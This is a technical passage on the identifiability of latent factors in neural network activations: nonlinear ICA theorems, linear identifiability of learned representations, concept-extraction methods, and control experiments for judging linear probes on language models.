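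The second assumption is that the mixing function is *injective*, meaning that different values of the sources never produce the same data. The function can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

The third is that the label takes at least nk + 1 sufficiently varied values, u₀ to uₙₖ. Each value has a list of nk parameters. If we subtract the list for u₀ from each of the others, none of the nk resulting lists may be a weighted sum of the rest.

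The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues sketches a short proof for a simpler case, which shows where the number comes from. The logarithm of the density p(x | u) is a sum of terms for the individual sources plus a term for how much f stretches space at that point. Subtracting the same expression for u₀ removes everything that doesn't depend on the label, including the stretching:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σ [λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) + constant.

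The left side depends only on the data, so it is the same for every solution that fits. For a given x, the right side is a linear equation with nk unknowns, the values Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ). Each new label value provides another equation. nk independent equations determine the unknowns, so the statistics of any two solutions that fit the data differ only by a linear map.

A linear map may still blend the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, this map reduces to a reordering if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and the statistic both rises and falls, as s² does. Each recovered coordinate then depends on a single source. Gaussian sources in which only the means change are the exception. Their statistic is s itself, and the ambiguity in the last row of the table remains no matter how many label values there are. For sources outside this family of distributions, the 2019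 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 2n + 1 label values and a similar condition on how varied they are.

With enough variety, the method works well on artificial data. Khemakhem and colleagues mixed five sources with a random neural network and divided the data into 40 labelled segments, with the sources distributed differently in each. The theorem requires at most 11 label values for five sources with up to two statistics each. iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true sources, while three autoencoders that didn't use the labels failed to recover them.

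With ten latent factors and two statistics each, there are 20 unknowns, so the theorem requires 21 label values. A yes-or-no concept label has two values, which provide one of the 20 equations needed.

The left side of that equation is, up to a constant, the log-odds that an ideal classifier would assign to the label. When only the variance of s₁ differs between the classes, it equals 0.375s₁² − 0.69, which determines the size of s₁ but not its sign. When both variances differ, it equals 0.375(s₁² + s₂²) − 1.39, which doesn't change under any rotation of s₁ and s₂. If there were a third source that the label didn't affect, in the first case one could rotate s₂ and s₃ into each other without changing the distribution of either class.

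Finer labels may not help either. A sentiment score from 1 to 21 has the right number of values, but if every extra point shifts the same parameters by the same amounts, all 20 differences are multiples of the same list of shifts and give only one independent equation. Similarly, five yes-or-no labels have 32 combinations but provide only five equations if their effects add up. An assessor should count the independent ways the labels change the factors, because there can be far fewer of these than there are categories.

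The theorem also assumes that there are no more latent factors than the data has dimensions, which is usually false for sparse autoencoders. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result covers discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Activations are real numbers, but a language model computes them from discrete tokens, so treating them as continuous is a further assumption.

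### How many examples it takes

These theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives how the necessary number of examples N grows:

N = constant × (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here n is the number of sources, ε is one minus the average correlation between recovered and true sources, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Δ measures how much the label changes the sources, and is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the source distributions for any two label values. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and doubling the number of sources takes roughly twice as many. The constant depends on the network and the loss, so the formula describes how the required sample size scales but doesn't give its actual value.

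Jiang assumes a smooth invertible mixing function, an encoder of limited complexity, a well-behaved loss, and a fit that finds the best solution for the sample. The label only has to satisfy Δ > 0, which means that any two of its values give different source distributions. This condition is much weaker than the one on nk + 1 values and can't replace it, as the two-source example shows. Shifting the mean of s₁ by 3 gives Δ = 4.5, while raising its variance to 4 gives Δ = 0.32. By the formula, the label that shifts the mean should need about one fourteenth as many examples, but it can't reveal the rotation however many examples there are. The formula is therefore informative only if the labels already meet the stronger condition.

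Jiang's simulations closely matched the predicted effects of n and Δ, but more data reduced the error far less than predicted. In theory, ten times as many examples should reduce the error by 68%. In the first configuration to show any improvement, the fitted trend implied a reduction of about 0.3%. Jiang attributes this to the training procedure, which doesn't reach the ideal fit that the theory assumes. Whatever the cause, collecting more labelled texts may not bring factors fitted to activations any closer to the truth.

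### Doing without labels

The alternative to a varied label is an assumption about how the sources mix. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) assume that each observed variable depends on only some of the sources. More precisely, for every source there must be a set of observed variables that share only that source. For instance, x₁ might depend on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Then x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃.

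Rotating the sources would typically make each observed variable depend on more of them, so choosing the sparsest mixing function can rule out the rotation. Under this assumption, Zheng and colleagues prove that the sources can be identified up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. Their proof also requires at least as many observed variables as sources, a smooth invertible mixing function whose slopes vary enough from point to point, and an estimated mixing function with no more dependencies than the true one.

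Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity. Their penalty limits how many units are active on one input, but not how many entries of the activation each unit can affect. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues therefore doesn't cover these units without a further argument that each concept affects only some of the entries, in the pattern the theorem requires.

Gresele and colleagues restrict the mixing function in another way. At a party, nobody arranges the speakers' positions to suit each other or the microphones, so the effects of different speakers on the recordings should not be finely tuned to one another. They express this geometrically by requiring that a small change in one source move the data at right angles to the movement caused by a small change in any other. This excludes a large class of the known wrong solutions, including many that the Darmois construction produces,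 but they do not prove that only correct solutions remain. A stronger condition can be too strict. The 2023 review notes that if the movements must also have equal, constant size, the only functions left are rotations, reflections and shifts, so the mixing is no longer nonlinear. The review also cites a 2022 result by Kivva and colleagues for functions made of flat pieces, the kind many neural networks compute.

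A method can also learn its own labels. *I Don't Need u* (Willetts and Paige, 2021) uses an autoencoder with a mixture prior, under which the codes fall into clusters. The autoencoder learns the clusters during training, and cluster membership replaces the label u. Across training runs from different random starts, its codes agreed as well as those of iVAE, which had real labels. Codes from ordinary variational autoencoders agreed only slightly less well.

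Willetts and Paige present this as an experimental finding and don't dispute the impossibility theorems. They attribute it to the architecture and training method favouring some solutions over others. That would make the results repeatable, but a procedure can reliably favour the wrong solution, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a theorem whose assumptions hold. They also point out that the choice of u affects which factors are recovered, so a researcher who groups objects by colour may get different factors from one who groups them by shape.

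### A label as the thing to predict

In all the theorems with an auxiliary variable, the label is used to tell the sources apart. No source has to resemble the label, and swapping "yes" and "no" makes no difference. The result is a complete set of sources, which the researcher still has to interpret. A probe, by contrast, is trained to predict the label, so training rewards any direction that predicts it. That direction doesn't have to be independent of anything else in the activation.

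Suppose an activation encodes two independent Gaussian sources, s₁ for how favourable a reviewer's opinion is and s₂ for how warm the tone is. Annotators mark a review as positive whenever s₁ + s₂ is above zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) then predicts every label correctly, but it has recovered the annotators' rule, which combines two sources that the network keeps separate. Because the probe's accuracy is already perfect, testing it on more reviews would not reveal the problem.

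The same label could not serve as an auxiliary variable here, because it breaks the assumption that the sources are independent within each class. A review with a cold tone is marked positive only if it expresses a very favourable opinion, so the two sources have a covariance of about −0.32 among positive reviews. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that an auxiliary variable computed from the data can violate conditional independence in this way. The same objection applies to concept labels, since annotators usually assign them after reading the text.

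Independence would have held if the annotators had responded to opinion alone. But assuming they did means assuming that their concept matches one of the network's sources, which is what the researcher set out to show. Labels that come before the text fit the theory better. For example, an experimenter might ask writers for favourable or unfavourable reviews, so that the label influences the content and the content determines the activation.

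A defender of probes could object that some ICA methods also train classifiers to predict a label. Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced *time-contrastive learning* in 2016, which trains a network to identify which segment of a time series each data point comes from. The network's last hidden layer provably recovers statistics of the sources up to a linear map. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner likewise train a network to distinguish real pairs of data and label from pairs with shuffled labels.

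These guarantees concern the hidden layers of a network that learns from many varied label values, and they assume that the classifier gets the log-odds exactly right. High accuracy is much easier to achieve than exact log-odds. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments very accurately but didn't separate the sources. Their own method, which has to model the whole distribution of the data, didn't fail this way.

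A probe for a yes-or-no concept is even further from meeting the conditions of these proofs. It is trained on only two label values, has no hidden layer of its own, and outputs a single number. The hidden layers belong to the frozen network, which may have learned from a much more varied target. A language model, for example, is trained to predict which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next.

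## When a network's activations hold the factor up to a linear map

A language model's varied training target constrains its activations far more than a yes-or-no label constrains a probe. If two such models make the same predictions, under fairly mild conditions their final activations differ only by a linear map, so any linear probe for one has an exact counterpart for the other. This result is probably the best theoretical support for linear probes, but it doesn't establish that a network has a sentiment factor, because a linear map can mix sentiment with anything else.

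### Networks with the same outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that choose among possible answers by comparing the activation with one vector per answer. If v_y is the vector for answer y, then

p(y | x) = exp(v_y·h(x)) / Σ exp(v_y′·h(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token and h(x) is the final activation, just before the last linear step. GPT-2, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form.

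Suppose two networks assign the same probability to every answer on every input. Their final activations are h and h′, each with M entries, and their answer vectors are v and v′.

1. The sum cancels from the ratio of the probabilities of two answers A and B, which leaves log p(A | x) − log p(B | x) = (v_A − v_B)·h(x).
2. The second network has the same probabilities, so (v′_A − v′_B)·h′(x) = (v_A − v_B)·h(x).
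3. M pairs of answers provide M such equations. With the differences between answer vectors as the rows of two matrices, L and L′, the equations become L′h′(x) = Lh(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, then h′(x) = L′⁻¹L h(x).

The matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every input, so a single linear map turns one network's activations into the other's.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of invertible matrices the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least M + 1 possible answers. The final activation of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 entries, so 769 tokens would be enough if their vectors point in enough different directions. A classifier that chooses between "favourable" and "unfavourable" provides one equation, which is enough only for an activation with a single entry.

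The diversity condition also excludes Sevetlidis's network with an extra entry that the head ignores. Every answer vector in that network has a zero in the last place, so their differences do too, and no choice of answers makes L invertible.

Suppose a linear probe w reads sentiment from h, and let h′ = Ah. Then the probe w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw reads the same thing from h′, because w′·h′ = w·h. Whether a linear probe can decode a concept from the final activation is therefore the same for all networks of this kind with the same outputs and the same number of activation entries, or, in Sevetlidis's terms, for every network in the fiber.

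The outputs cannot determine more than this. Let s₁ again be the reviewer's opinion and s₂ the warmth of the tone. One network has the activation (s₁, s₂) and an answer vector (a, b) for some token. Another has the activation (s₁ + s₂, s₂) and the answer vector (a, b − a). Both networks compute the same value for that token, since a(s₁ + s₂) + (b − a)s₂ = as₁ + bs₂. If every answer vector changes in this way, the two networks have identical outputs, although only the first has an entry for opinion alone.

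Real networks never have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs support a weaker conclusion. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar final activations. The proof above suggests why, since it relies on the logarithms of probabilities, including those of very rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a hundred million, the logarithms differ by 4.6, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence.

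Roeder and colleagues therefore measured how close trained networks come to having activations that differ only by a linear map. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of activations correlate as strongly as possible. An average correlation of 1 means that a linear map converts one set into the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional activations, where all the assumptions held, two networks with different random starts reached an average correlation close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that matched the top and bottom halves of small photographs, the correlation rose with more data and with larger networks.

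They also compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As the theory predicts, activations correlated much more strongly between models at the final layer than at three earlier layers. The original theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because their activations have different lengths. Nelson and colleagues credit Marconato and colleagues (2025) with an extension to such cases, which guarantees a linear relation only within a subspace of the activations.

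### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier work often ran together. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every ideal training run produces the same activations, up to a simple transformation. It is *structurally identifiable* if those activations also match the factors that generated the data. They allow for a small error ε in both definitions. With h₁ and h₂ for the activations from two runs, u for the true factors and T for a transformation of the permitted kind, such as a linear map or a rotation:

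- statistical: for any two runs, some T gives ‖h₁ − T(h₂)‖ ≤ ε;
- structural: for every run, some T gives ‖T(h₁) − u‖ ≤ ε.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, possibly with a larger error, because two runs that both match u must match each other. The converse is false. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues establishes only statistical identifiability, since it compares two networks without reference to the true factors.

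Two networks can even agree perfectly without having learned anything. Recall the random network that turns a review's word counts x into the activation Rx. Suppose the activation has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and draw two random matrices, R₁ and R₂. For practically every draw,

h₂ = R₂x = R₂R₁⁻¹h₁,

so an exact linear map connects the two networks. An assessor who measured only their agreement would give them a perfect score.

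Training does not remove the difficulty. If every run learns only the word tally from the earlier toy network, the runs will agree with each other, but a probe for opinion will fail on sarcastic reviews in the same way in every run. Agreement up to a linear map also applies equally to every direction, whether or not it has a name in English. If a probe for s₁ carries over from one run to the next, so do probes for s₁ + s₂ and for 0.3s₁ − 0.8s₂.

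Disagreement between runs is more informative. If a factor found in one run has no linear counterpart in another run with nearly the same outputs, the claim that the task led the network to learn that factor becomes hard to defend.

### Classifiers that recover the generating factors

A structural result needs assumptions about where the data come from. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume the following:

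- Each input x comes from a list of d hidden factors z, which is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Different values of z produce different inputs.
- Each class k has a centre μ_k on the sphere, and its members cluster symmetrically around it, with p(z | k) ∝ exp(κμ_k·z). A larger κ means tighter clusters.
- There are enough classes, with centres spread widely enough over the sphere.
- Training finds the best possible value of the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(correct class | x).

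They prove that the classifier's final activations are then a linear function of z. One can see why from the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class k as

p(k | x) = exp(κμ_k·z) / Σ exp(κμ_j·z).

These probabilities have the same form as those of a network with activation z and answer vectors κμ_k. A classifier with the lowest possible loss gives exactly these probabilities, so its activations equal z up to a linear map. The data-generating process takes the place of the second network.

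The classes don't have to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks that learn to give each training example its own arbitrary label. This helps explain how a network could acquire factors that nobody labelled during training.

The first test of the theorem used artificial data with 1,000 examples and measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear map could recover. With 100 classes and κ = 10, the map recovered 99.8% for five factors, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for 20. Much tighter clusters (κ = 50) reduced the five-factor figure to 65.5%. The map still recovered 99.6% when a Gaussian replaced the assumed distribution, but only 85.4% with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

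They then used DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known factors. They trained networks to predict only the category of the object in each image, and fitted linear predictors for other factors. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of these factors.

| Dataset and factor | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
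| Shapes3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cars3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D real images, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The result for object size is impressive, but the result for position in dSprites is weak evidence about the network, because the pixels alone were nearly enough to recover it. Reizinger and colleagues left out factors such as orientation, which repeat after a full turn and so may not fit along a straight line.

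The most realistic test used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs that annotators marked for factors such as pose, colour and background. Linear probes on two classifiers did better than chance on most factors. Probes on untrained networks or raw pixels also succeeded for some factors, including whether the object was darker or brighter than usual. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true generating factors.

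The theorem's assumptions are hard to check on a language model. The classes would be the possible next tokens, and the texts preceding each token would have to cluster symmetrically around a centre in an unobservable space. Even if they did, s₁ + s₂ would be just as decodable as s₁. The theorem would therefore support the claim that the activations contain opinion in linear form, but not that opinion is one of the network's own variables.

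### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often probe the middle layers of a network, where the argument about answer vectors no longer applies because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues extend statistical identifiability to these layers by limiting how much the later layers distort distances. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and all ideal runs compute the same outputs. Then the middle activations of any two runs match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

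ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. If L = 0, the later layers preserve distances exactly. Two inputs must then be as far apart in one run's activations as in the other's, because their outputs are the same distance apart in both, and only rigid movements preserve all distances.

The bound tightens slowly as L falls. The square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01. The theorem fails if the later layers ignore an entry, because they then shrink distances along it to zero. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, but they note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. When they controlled the distortion in autoencoders for handwritten digits, less distortion led to closer agreement between runs.

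They also aligned pairs of existing models and measured the average error as a percentage of the diameter of the activation space. For two runs of Pythia-160m, the error was 13.1% with the best linear map and 15.0% with the best rigid map. The runs are clearly related, but they fall some way short of the exact match in the ideal theorem.

Linear ICA can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. It first transforms the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. In theory, this leaves only their order and signs undetermined. On the Pythia pair, ICA achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rigid map achieved over reordering the coordinates alone. On a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, it achieved 40%.

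To reach structural identifiability this way, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and that an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. Some simple images come close to meeting these assumptions. For example, sliding a white square sideways changes the picture at a constant rate. On four image datasets, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised its score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how well each unit encodes only one factor. Text is less promising, because a small change of opinion might alter one word of a review or all of it.

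### Reading a factor and writing it

Even if the activations are a linear function of the factors, a probe's weights need not be the direction along which the network stores the factor. Return to the network with

h = (s₁ + s₂, s₂),

where s₁ is opinion and s₂ is warmth. The probe w = (1, −1) reads opinion perfectly, since w·h = s₁ + s₂ − s₂ = s₁. But if the opinion rises by 1 while the warmth stays the same, h changes by (1, 0). The network writes opinion along (1, 0), and the probe reads it along (1, −1).

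Suppose a researcher adds w to the activation to make the network's continuation more favourable. The result is (s₁ + s₂ + 1, s₂ − 1). The second entry is warmth, which has fallen by 1. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives an opinion of s₁ + 2. The later layers will therefore process a review that is colder as well as more favourable. The probe's output rises by 2, which reflects the change in opinion but not the drop in warmth.

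In general, if h = As, the columns of A are the writing directions and the rows of A⁻¹ are the reading directions. Each factor's reading direction must be perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other factors, so that changes in them don't affect the reading. The reading and writing directions coincide, up to length, only if the writing directions are perpendicular to each other. Here the writing directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which meet at 45 degrees. In the network with h = (s₁, s₂), the reading and writing directions do coincide, yet both networks can have identical outputs.

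Multiplying the covariance matrix of h by the probe w sometimes gives the writing direction. If s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the product is (1, 0), which is the correct direction. But if the factors have a correlation of 0.5, the product is (1.5, 0.5), and adding it to h changes warmth half as much as opinion. Subtracting the average activation of negative reviews from that of positive ones has the same problem, because positive reviews also tend to be warm.

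Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that if a method recovers the factors only up to a linear map, adding one of its directions to an activation can change every concept the method covers. Identifying the factors up to a linear map can thus justify reading a concept with a probe, but steering one concept at a time requires identifying them up to order and scale.

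### Recovering individual concepts from existing activations

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how to work out which extra assumptions would be enough. In their framework, an explanation of the activations consists of a distribution of concepts and a process that mixes the concepts into activations. If two explanations fit equally well, then under their technical conditions some function τ translates the concepts of one into those of the other. This function must be compatible with the assumptions about both the distribution and the mixing, and the remaining ambiguity is the set of functions that meet this requirement.

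Linear ICA illustrates the method. If the mixing is linear, τ can be any invertible linear map. If the concepts must also be independent and have equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain. If at most one concept can also be Gaussian, τ can change only the concepts' order and signs.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when one can recover concepts from a finished image model without labels. All their results assume that h = Dz, where z is the list of true concepts and D is an invertible square matrix. There must therefore be exactly as many concepts as activation entries. Each of the following sets of conditions then identifies the concepts up to order and scale:

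| Method | Condition on the concepts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The activations store concepts at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, at most one Gaussian | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Small changes in different concepts affect different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | Such changes move the image at right angles, and their relative sizes vary between images |

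The last two methods also require a "faithful" encoder, which responds only to changes in the image that the concepts can cause. On artificial images, both methods recovered the concepts perfectly when their conditions held. On a dataset of simple shapes with six kinds of factor, ICA did better when the factors were uncorrelated, scoring 0.652 on a measure of one-to-one matching, against 0.369 for disjoint mechanisms. When two factors were strongly correlated, ICA fell to 0.311 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.392.

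Leemann and colleagues admit that real images rarely satisfy the conditions strictly. Language fits them even less well. A word such as "superb" expresses both opinion and warmth, so the two concepts don't affect separate parts of the text. A researcher can check whether labelled concepts are correlated, but can't check whether unlisted concepts are independent or confirm that there are as many concepts as activation entries.

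*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a weighted sum a·z of hidden variables z. Its labels take the form of filtered datasets. Someone is assumed to filter a general collection, keeping inputs whose concept value appears to be about b, with Gaussian errors of judgement. Recovering n concepts takes the general collection and n + 1 suitably varied filtered datasets, however many hidden variables there are. For five concepts, one general and six filtered datasets are enough. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first and not the second. The method recovers each concept's value up to scale and shift.

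This model of data collection also provides a direct justification for a linear probe. Suppose one dataset filters for a concept value of about b₁ and another for about b₀, with the same error variance σ². The density of each is the density of the general collection times a Gaussian factor, so in their ratio the general density cancels and so do the squares of a·z. What remains is

log-odds = (b₁ − b₀)(a·z)/σ² + constant.

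If the activations are an invertible linear function of *z*, a linear probe has the right form, and with unlimited data it recovers the concept even if the concept is correlated with others. A researcher can partly test these assumptions by checking whether a nonlinear probe predicts held-out labels better than a linear one. If it does, the assumptions are wrong. Otherwise, the linear probe may have recovered *a*, but *a* describes what the people doing the filtering responded to, which may again be opinion plus warmth.

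Rajendran and colleagues found some of the predicted pattern in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The concept values that linear probes gave for one version were approximately linearly related to those for the other. They caution that the theory doesn't explain CLIP's behaviour, because CLIP's training objective differs from the one they analyse.

Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts instead of concept labels. For each pair, the autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two activations from as few active units as possible. Concepts that stay the same within a pair cancel out. In the example with h = (s₁ + s₂, s₂), suppose half the pairs differ only in opinion and half only in warmth. The differences then lie along (1, 0) or (1, 1), and an autoencoder with those two directions needs one active unit per pair. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would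 need two units for every pair that differs in warmth, or 1.5 per pair on average, so the sparsest solution consists of the writing directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that this works in general, up to order and scale, given four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent writing directions, so there are at most as many of them as activation entries.
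3. The changes in the pairs cover every combination of directions in concept space, in the sense that they span it.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The proof also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair. Researchers who write their own pairs can keep some concepts fixed while changing others, but nobody knows which concepts changed in pairs drawn from ordinary text. A switch from English to French has no continuous range of sizes, so it violates the fourth assumption as stated, although Joshi and colleagues refer to a weaker condition that is also sufficient. In their experiments, the units matched concept labels more closely than the units of ordinary SAEs did.

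For ordinary SAEs, Squires and Ravikumar adapt a guarantee from dictionary learning, an older method that also expresses data as sums of a few directions. Suppose at most s concepts are active at once, every combination of s concepts can occur, and the activations are exactly linear in the concepts. If every set of 2s writing directions is linearly independent, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale. The condition involves 2s directions because two codes with s active units each can differ in up to 2s places. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy the condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2, where the activation (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

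Standard SAEs don't enforce this independence, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover them. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for identifiability after training. Checking every set of 64 directions is infeasible, because an SAE with 131,000 units, of which up to 32 can be active at once, has about 10²³⁸ such sets. The requirement that every combination of concepts can occur is also doubtful for language, where many combinations make no sense.

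If a method separates the factors, labels are needed only to match them to human concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) provides two ways to do this with few labels. One is a linear estimator with guarantees for a finite number of examples. The other allows nonlinear relations, but its guarantees hold only as the number of examples grows without limit. Both require a representation that already separates the factors, which cannot be assumed when training a linear probe on a language model's activations.

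## Checking what a probe could have learned on its own

Few published probes come with evidence that the identifiability conditions hold. An assessor usually has a set of labelled texts, a probe and its accuracy, and part of that accuracy may not come from what the network learned. Controls measure that part by repeating the experiment with something replaced, such as the labels or the network's weights, and comparing the scores.

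| Control | What the assessor does | What a clear lead over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts | Scores the probe on new texts | The probe only memorised its training texts |
| Shuffled labels | Deals the labels out again at random | Test labels leaked into training, or chance is higher than assumed |
| Random directions | Replaces the fitted direction with a random one | The classes differ along almost any direction |
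| Control task | Gives each word its own random label | The probe could as easily have learned any labelling of words |
| Random network | Replaces the trained weights with random ones | The architecture and the input are enough |
| Input baseline | Trains a classifier on the text alone | Simple properties of the text are enough |
| Conditional probing | Gives the baseline's input to both probes | The activation only repeats what the baseline contains |

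Apart from the random network, which needs a second set of activations, these controls add little work.

### Why training accuracy means so little

With thousands of weights, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing N points into two groups a flat boundary can produce. Suppose the activations have d entries and the points have no special alignments (no three on a line in two dimensions, for instance). A linear probe can then produce

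2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the four corners of a square, N is 4 and d is 2, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. In the two exceptions, opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ.

The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of 4,097 texts and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. It can fit nearly all labellings of 7,500 texts but only about one in 10¹⁷ labellings of 9,000. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers these figures. Even so, a perfect fit to a few thousand training texts is no evidence that the network represents anything.

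Held-out texts solve this problem, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to them. But a probe can still score well by using irrelevant features that the held-out texts share with the training texts. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed for five factors in judgments of blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. Many of their stories came from templates covering eight types of scenario, so with a random split, a probe could have gained accuracy by recognising a template. They therefore trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth.

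Small, balanced datasets can also push a control below chance. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and four of the true ones and two of the false ones are in the training set. The test set then has one true and three false statements, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth will tend to get most of them wrong. If a control scores well below 50%, an assessor should suspect the way the data was split.

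### Shuffled labels and random directions

In the shuffled-label control, the assessor reassigns the labels at random, trains a new probe on them and tests it on held-out texts. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used this control on probes that sort prompts into three classes by the state of the evidence in them. Across 13 language models, accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.332, which is what guessing would achieve.

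This shows that the experiment is sound, but not that the network contributed anything. The probe on Network B, which had random weights but preserved word counts, would also drop from 95% to 50%, because word counts do not predict shuffled labels either. The control also does not measure how much the probe can compute on its own, since no probe of any size can predict random labels on new texts.

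*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which answer the language model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation, reached 87.98%, while the same kind of probe trained on random labels did no better than chance. This comparison doesn't show whether the probe reads out the answer or computes it, because a probe that computed the answer would also fail on random labels. The paper nonetheless infers that the attention probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation.

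A random direction involves no fitting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The fitted directions reached at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models.

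Random directions would have averaged an AUROC of about 0.5 in any case, because a direction that scores 0.8 has an opposite that scores 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. Individual draws could still have strayed far from 0.5, but in this study they stayed close to it, which rules out a difference between the classes so large that almost any direction would detect it. The probe could still have learned a difference in style, because the test prompts came from a benchmark and the others from real conversations, and a direction fitted to style would also beat a random one.

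Random directions are weak controls because they are usually nearly orthogonal to the direction being tested. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and any given direction averages 1/4,096. A direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels is a stronger control because it comes from the same fitting procedure. Yu and colleagues used both controls when they altered activations.

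### Control tasks and selectivity

A control that measures what a probe can learn by itself needs random labels that carry over to new texts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) met this need by attaching the labels to words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. For example, "run" might always be tagged as an adjective and "the" as a verb.

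A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can then succeed on new sentences, as long as their words also appeared in training. The measure that Hewitt and Liang propose is

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. Besides part-of-speech tagging, they used the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control version assigns each word a random rule that attaches it to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence.

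| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
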